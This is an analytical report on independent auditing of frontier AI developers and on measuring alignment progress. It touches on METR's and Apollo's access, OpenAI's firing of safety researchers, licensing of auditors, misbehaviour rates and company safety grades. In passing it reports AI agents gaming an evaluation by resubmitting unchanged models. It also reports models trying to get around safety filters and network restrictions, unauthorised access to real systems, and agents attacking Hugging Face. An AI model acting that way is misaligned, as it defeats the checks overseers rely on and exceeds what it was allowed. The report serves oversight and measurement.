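The METR arrangement at Anthropic could reach AAL-2 across much of the company if the team reads governance records as well as technical ones. It cannot reach AAL-3 while the model architecture is off limits, because auditors at that level can inspect everything. Apollo's and METR's assessments at OpenAI have the technical depth of AAL-2 for particular models and questions but don't cover the organisation. METR's *Updates*, its list of publications, includes no report up to 5 November identified as coming from the embedded team at Anthropic, so these placements are based on the terms of access,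 not the quality of the work.

Six people may not be enough even with good access. Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that METR's staff will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He sells security services and has not audited Anthropic. But a developer that releases a new model every few months produces many documents, and it would help if the team published a list of those it did not have time to read.

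### Who pays, and who can keep findings back

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It relies on donations, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do give it access to their models and free tokens (units of billed usage). METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

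In theory, METR's funding already meets one of the conditions for AAL-3, which is that the money comes from someone other than the audited company. If oversight at that level cost $5 million a year for each company, $71 million would pay for four companies for about three and a half years, though METR has other work to fund. So lack of money is probably not the main reason assessments at this level don't exist yet. An evaluator that needs no fee still needs the company's permission to do an assessment, so METR could lose access over a harsh report without losing any funding.

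Commercial assessors have other ties to AI companies. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may reflect well on Goodfire's motives, but a firm is awkwardly placed to judge a company that has tried to buy it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, a waiting period before people move between an AI company and its auditor, and standard audit terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

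Companies' fear of leaks is also reasonable. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the other they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

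The best safeguard in any of these agreements is METR's right to dispute Anthropic's redactions in public. A public dispute does not reveal the redacted material, but it tells readers that the assessor and the company disagree. The safeguard works less well if the assessor keeps quiet to protect the relationship, as METR sometimes did about less important claims in its pilot. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

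### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors also depend on the developer's staff being willing to talk to them. Shortly before 8 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who say it punished them for being outspoken. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He thinks he was really fired for warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took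 this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' open letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI maintains that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that there was "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They also said that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it would still bring in outside assessors, which it did five weeks later. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the researchers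 had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and OpenAI's reply that the misconduct went further.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule and also annoy managers by raising concerns, and a company might enforce the rule more strictly against such a person. To find out, an auditor would need the investigation file and records of how OpenAI treated others who broke the same policy. METR knows what Korbak told it and could confirm or contradict part of the story, though its confidentiality obligations may prevent that.

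The effect on outside assessment doesn't depend entirely on who is right. The researchers write in their letter that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. If the rules about what staff may tell an assessor are unclear, a cautious employee will say little. OpenAI's list of approved staff may help, because people on it know they have permission. But those who are not on it now have a strong reason not to approach Apollo at all, and they may include the people who know most about a problem.

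### Licensing the auditors

Some people would address the problem of independence by having governments license private verification bodies. A developer would choose a licensed body, which would examine the developer against approved standards and issue a certificate. In the United States, supporters usually want to reward certified developers with some protection from lawsuits.

The case for licensing private auditors is that few governments have enough technical experts to inspect frontier developers themselves, and private bodies can hire faster and update their methods more often. A licence also gives the state leverage over them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of listed American companies since 2002. The new body could withdraw accreditation from an auditor that did poor work, so an auditor would lose much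 more by approving a bad company than it would gain in fees. Licensing could also settle in advance the terms of access, which METR and Apollo have had to negotiate with each company.

Critics point to the credit-rating agencies. Bond issuers paid the agencies for ratings and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the result. American regulators had also written ratings into their rules, so investors needed them whether or not they were accurate. Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. The US commission that investigated the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. A licensed AI verifier that depends on developers' fees would face much the same temptation to give favorable results.

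Supporters can answer that the main fault was the payment system, which a legislature could change. For instance, developers could pay into a common fund and the state could assign the verifiers, which would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. But the comparison with ratings may be too generous to AI verifiers. Mortgage borrowers either pay or they don't, so the agencies' errors came to light within a few years, whereas a certified model's hidden objective might go undiscovered until the model does serious harm. An overseer would struggle to tell good verifiers from bad ones without some independent way to check their results, such as planting faults in models and seeing which verifiers find them.

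Protecting certified developers from lawsuits could also weaken their incentive to make repairs. Suppose a repair would cost a developer $1 million and save it $3 million in expected damages. If a certificate would defeat four-fifths of the claims, the repair would save the developer only $600,000, and it would have no financial reason to go ahead. The people it harms would also lose most of their compensation, and courts would have fewer chances to order companies to hand over internal records. But without some reward, few developers might seek a certificate voluntarily. A legislature could avoid this dilemma by making audits compulsory, or it could offer a smaller reward, such as preference in government contracts. Brundage and colleagues suggest building audits into public procurement and giving legal protection to auditors and researchers who act in good faith, without leaving a gap in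 liability.

### What the rules ask auditors to examine

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, is mostly about developers rather than their models. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

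OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, which it describes as a promise of "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro. This is a fair reading, since monitors and release tests are safety controls. But most of the work concerns how particular models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehavior. A company can therefore present mostly model-level evaluation as progress on a promise about its internal controls, and no regulator has the power to require more.

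California's SB 813, in the form legislators considered in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A certificate would have helped the developer defend itself against injury lawsuits. The certificate would have covered the product, but a body applying for designation would have had to explain how it would get developers to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, so it would have learned something about the company too. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would have required auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence, and left the choice of what to audit to other laws.

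SB 53, which is in force, requires large frontier developers to publish how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. It does not require them to use outside evaluators, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

### What nobody outside has examined

Outside assessors have looked at unreleased models, training data, internal monitoring and the pace of research. Much less is public about the people who run these companies. None of the assessors described here has published findings on how a developer pays its executives and safety staff, or whether their bonuses depend on launch dates. None has reported reading board minutes or holding a drill in which an employee halts a training run.

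No outside assessor has published a review of how any frontier developer approves ordinary updates, such as a new system prompt or a small retraining job, although changes of this kind caused the failures of GPT-4o and Grok. There is also no independent report on how Anthropic decided to drop its requirement to pause. METR has reviewed the company's risk reports, but those came after that decision.

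Outside assessors may soon be able to check more. METR's team at Anthropic can report on the company's practices, and the published terms exclude board papers and pay only if they are legally privileged. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That would be the first published outside examination of a release decision at a frontier developer. It would show whether test results reach the people who decide, though perhaps not what else they consider.

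## How progress would be measured under each definition

Showing progress requires measuring the same thing twice and getting a better result the second time. Several measures already exist for alignment as a property of the model, but there are fewer for a definition that also includes the developer's governance, and most of those depend on what companies choose to publish.

### Misbehaviour rates and detection rates

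A misbehaviour rate is the share of test scenarios in which a model does something it should not, such as the covert actions that training reduced in o3. An audit detection rate is the share of planted faults that auditors find, as in AuditBench.

A trend in misbehaviour rates can mislead if the test's sensitivity changes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of scenarios and the test detects half of those cases, so the developer reports 2%. The next model misbehaves in 3% of scenarios, but an improved test detects 80% of those cases, so the developer reports 2.4%. The reported rate rose even though the model improved. Running the new test on the old model would give a rate of 3.2%, which would reveal the improvement. Developers who publish trends should therefore retest older models whenever they change the test.

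Some published rates are too coarse to show a trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, says that internal monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, gives the same limit for similar behaviour. The true rate could have risen or fallen tenfold between the two reports without making either statement false.

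### Automated alignment researchers

Some of the clearest progress so far under the model-only definition comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which tested whether AI agents could find ways to train known faults out of other models. The study covered ten faults that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

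For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It then shared the result with the others and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model and never saw the test questions.

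Each score combined results from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closed. A method that raised the result from 60% to 90% closed 75% of the gap. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root. A method that closed 75% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would average 50% but have a geometric mean of zero, so agents had to improve every benchmark. A separate check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

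The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the best-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents had not known about, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations run by the auditing tool Petri, the trained models did better on almost every fault. But the gains varied widely in size. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception. For sycophancy, the complete set-up closed 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another.

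Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas, which covered seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation in the scores had a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring method would look about five points better than it was. Some agents exploited this variation. A monitor confirmed 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score.

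At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, plus the computing for training. If improving a known benchmark is this cheap, a falling misbehaviour rate on a public benchmark is weak evidence about faults that nobody has written a benchmark for. Chen and colleagues found that gains from training against only one benchmark did not generalise. They also list unknown and rare faults as a main way their approach could fail, because the agents would have nothing to optimise.

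Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, that automated research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, because much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check. The developer would then be wrongly confident that its next model was aligned. Chen and colleagues mostly avoid this by using benchmarks to judge what works, but this restricts them to faults that people can already measure.

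Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. They did not test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

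Under the definition that includes the developer's governance, the study covers only the model's part of the problem. It could even make the governance part harder, because agents that can propose dozens of fixes in a weekend give the people who approve updates more to check.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A model may do better on a safety test just because it is more capable. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general ability and found that the two rose together on many of the benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. They called it "safetywashing" to present gains in capability as progress in safety.

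One remedy is to subtract the safety gain expected from capability alone. Suppose, among past models, each extra point on a capability index went with two extra points on a safety test. If a new model gains five points on the index and 12 on the safety test, ten of those 12 would be expected from its capability gain, and only the other two are evidence of better safety work.

The study by Chen and colleagues controls for capability differently, because half an hour of training on a fixed model left its general ability little chance to rise. This would be much harder with commercial releases. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, but the model is also substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 across the board, so the audit scores cannot show how much of the gain came from alignment work.

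Some current measures have worsened as capability improved. Opus 5 is more accurate than Opus 4.8 overall but makes up facts slightly more often. Mythos 5.1 outperforms Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. These measures are more useful for tracking alignment because a developer can't improve them just by building a stronger model.

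### Developers' own risk ratings

Anthropic also gives an overall rating to the risk that its models' misaligned actions will substantially enable very harmful outcomes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) contains an early version, which METR reviewed independently. The wording of the rating has changed several times since.

| Models rated | Rating |
|---|---|
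| Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Low |

Between July and September 2026 the rating got worse, but the models' behaviour changed only a little. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on Anthropic's behavioural audit and better than Mythos 5. Anthropic attributes the new rating to greater uncertainty after it disclosed its models' unauthorised access to real systems. In its August risk report, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low. Reduced confidence in the evidence is a good reason to change a rating, but someone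 comparing the two labels could easily conclude that the newer models were more misaligned.

The rating and the behavioural scores can also diverge in the other direction. Opus 5 had the best audit scores of any Claude model, yet Anthropic rated its risk higher than that of models released before Mythos Preview. The rating concerns possible harm, so it also depends on how much people rely on the models, what the models can access and how well they could hide their actions. Better monitoring could lower the rating without any change to a model, so it is not a clean measure of alignment under the model-only definition.

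The labels also have no numbers attached. If "very low" means one in 10,000 and "low" means one in 1,000, the risk rose tenfold, but if they mean 1% and 2%, it doubled. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had said "low" where the main text said "very low". A reader of the summary would have struggled to spot the mistake, because the word "low" can't be checked against a test result.

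Outside readers have questioned how much evidence supports the labels. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's analysis of the August report, breaks the rating into separate claims, including that the misalignment Anthropic has already seen is not catastrophic and that severe misalignment it hasn't seen is very unlikely. The second claim is much harder to support with tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, but it argues that the card's reassurance sometimes goes further than its evidence, partly because the judges are models very similar to the one under test.

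### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to an existing measure under the institution-inclusive definition. It grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its staff gathered public documents and companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven independent experts then graded each area, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

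| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | D | F |
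| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | D- | F |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was 0.02 below the 2.3 cutoff for a C+.

The index measures both conduct and disclosure. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing and only four concern governance. The top three companies all got their best grade for information sharing. Companies that publish no safety framework score badly on frameworks whatever they do in private. But the experts consider conduct when there is public evidence of it. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

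Two events show how much conduct the index can miss. Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its requirement to pause training, but its overall grade stayed at C+. The experts criticised the change and recommended reversing it, so they may have taken off a few points within the C+ band, or the company may have made up for it elsewhere. OpenAI led the risk assessment area in an index whose evidence ended about five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Some OpenAI staff had already seen warning signs by then, but outside experts working from public documents could not have known that.

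The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford University, measures only disclosure. On such an index, a developer that openly described a reckless update process could outscore a careful developer that said nothing. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, because the researchers changed the indicators and set stricter standards for several of them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives Meta's score as 60 in 2024 and 31 in 2025, a drop that would be alarming on a fixed scale but is hard to interpret because the scale changed.

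### Measures that nobody yet publishes

An auditor with access could measure a developer's conduct more directly, for example by the share of commitments the developer keeps, the share of its updates that outsiders audit, and the time it takes to act on a warning. No organisation appears to publish any of these measures regularly for frontier developers.

Withdrawn promises can distort the share of promises kept. A developer that breaks three of its 20 promises has kept 85%, but if it withdraws those three before anyone checks, it has kept 17 out of 17. The auditor should count withdrawn promises separately and report 17 kept, none broken and three withdrawn. This matters in practice because the experts behind the Future of Life Institute's index say that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause.

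The share of updates audited is easier to define, if the auditor has a complete list of updates and chooses the sample at random. Suppose a developer released 20 updates in a year and skipped its own process for four of them. An auditor who examined five updates would find at least one skipped case about 72% of the time, and one who examined ten would do so about 96% of the time. But the share audited doesn't measure how carefully the auditor looked, so a careful audit of five updates could be worth more than an inattentive audit of all 20.

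For response times, the result depends on when the clock starts. Between them, Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 include both very fast and very slow examples:

- According to The Next Web, contractors were able to use several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, without the filters that block biological-weapons requests. The gap stayed open for several weeks, but the company contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it.
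- Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases of unauthorised access on 30 July. The search missed a fourth, from January, which the company found in August while preparing transcripts for METR.

Anthropic's response to the first problem took 90 minutes measured from when the company noticed it, and several weeks measured from when the fault began. The second measure is more informative because it also reflects how well the company looks for problems, but it can make a company look worse for searching. Suppose a developer has three known incidents, each found within a day, and a thorough search then uncovers one that is 210 days old. Its average time to detection rises from one day to about 53, whereas it would have stayed at one day without the search. An auditor should therefore report how thoroughly each company searched as well as how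 quickly it found problems.

### Two developers compared

An invented example shows how these measures can lead to different verdicts. Developer A cuts its model's misbehaviour rate from 4% to 1% and withdraws a commitment to pause training if a model outgrows its safeguards. Developer B's model stays at 4%, but B opens its update process to outside auditors. Both use the same test with the same sensitivity.

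Under the model-only definition, only A has progressed. B's auditors may make its 4% figure more believable, but B's model behaves as it did before.

Under the institution-inclusive definition, A has improved in one respect and got worse in another, so whether it has progressed overall depends on how much each counts. B has improved in one respect and got worse in none, as long as opening the process to auditors counts as better governance. Audits may improve governance as well as reveal it, because staff may take more care when they expect a check and the company may fix what the auditors find. If audits change nothing, they only reveal how the company is governed.

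To combine the two parts, someone has to put them on a common scale. Suppose the model's score is 100 minus ten points for each percentage point of misbehaviour, and a panel gives both developers 60 out of 100 for governance at the start. After the changes, the panel gives developer A 50 and developer B 75.

| | Both at the start | Developer A now | Developer B now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model score | 60 | 90 | 60 |
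| Governance score | 60 | 50 | 75 |
| Average | 60 | 70 | 67.5 |
| Weakest part | 60 | 50 | 60 |

With an average, both have progressed and A is slightly ahead. With a weakest-part rule, which takes the lower of the two scores, A has regressed and B has not changed. A profile reports the scores separately, so A has gained 30 points on its model and lost 10 on governance, while B has gained 15 on governance. The geometric mean of gains that Chen and colleagues used would give both developers zero, because each has a part that did not improve.

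The average depends on choices that have little to do with either developer. A stays ahead only if the model counts for more than about 45% of the total. The scale matters even more. If the model's score were the share of tests it passed, A would go from 96 to 99 and B would stay at 96. A's average would then fall from 78 to 74.5 and B's would rise to 85.5, reversing the ranking without any change in the developers.

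An average also fits the institution-inclusive definition badly, because a company with a perfect model and no working governance would score 50. The weakest-part rule avoids this, but it gives B no credit for a real improvement. If the Future of Life Institute graded each company by its lowest area, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would fail, whereas only three fail overall now.

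### What each measure costs

The model-only measure can improve while a developer's governance gets weaker. A's customers would see a better model and no sign that the company had given itself more freedom to take risks with the next one. Something similar happened at Anthropic, which reported its best alignment scores to date five months after it removed its pledge to pause, though people disagree about whether this weakened its governance.

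The wider measure is harder to compare between companies, because governance has no equivalent of a misbehaviour rate that two assessors could reproduce. It also counts paperwork as alignment, since a developer that raised its governance score from 60 to 80 by writing better policies would gain ten points on the average without changing anything users receive. If real use resembled the tests, B's users would see 40,000 cases of misbehaviour in every million conversations and A's would see 10,000, so it would be odd to tell B's users that theirs was the product that had become more aligned.

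Counting governance only for its effect on future behaviour would avoid arbitrary weights. Suppose A might release a bad update that raises its misbehaviour rate to 20%, while B's auditors would always stop such an update. A's expected rate is then 1% plus 19 points multiplied by the chance of a bad update, which equals B's 4% when that chance is about 16%. Below that, A's users are better off, and above it, B's are. Supporters of either definition could use the expected rate, but nobody has the data to estimate the chance of a bad update. The rate also leaves out company wrongdoing that never affects a model's behaviour, such as punishing staff who raise concerns.

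### Keeping two scores

Until such data exist, publishing two separate scores with no total would hide the least information. The model's score would be listed with the version tested and the sensitivity of the test. The governance score would be listed with the assessor's level of access, perhaps as an AI Assurance Level, and would be split into disclosure and conduct. Readers who disagree about what alignment means could then at least agree on the facts about A and B.

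The main objection to separate scores is that people want a single answer. Buyers, journalists and legislators would probably add the scores together or look at only one, and companies would advertise whichever was higher. A minimum for each score would help, because a regulator could require at least 70 on both without computing a total. A and B would both fail that test, for different reasons.

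The choice of definition would then matter less for measurement, but it would still affect contracts and funding. If a hospital's contract required an "aligned" model, A might qualify under the model-only definition, but its governance score could disqualify it under the institution-inclusive one. The definition could also affect how much money research funders put into better audits of companies, because the automated researchers' results count fully as alignment progress under the model-only definition but as at most half of it under the institution-inclusive one.

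The two scores are not completely independent, because developers usually run most of their own evaluations, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. If B's auditors confirm that its tests are honest, its 4% is fairly reliable. A's 1% comes from a company whose update process nobody outside has examined, so anyone using that number has to decide how much to trust it, whichever definition they hold.
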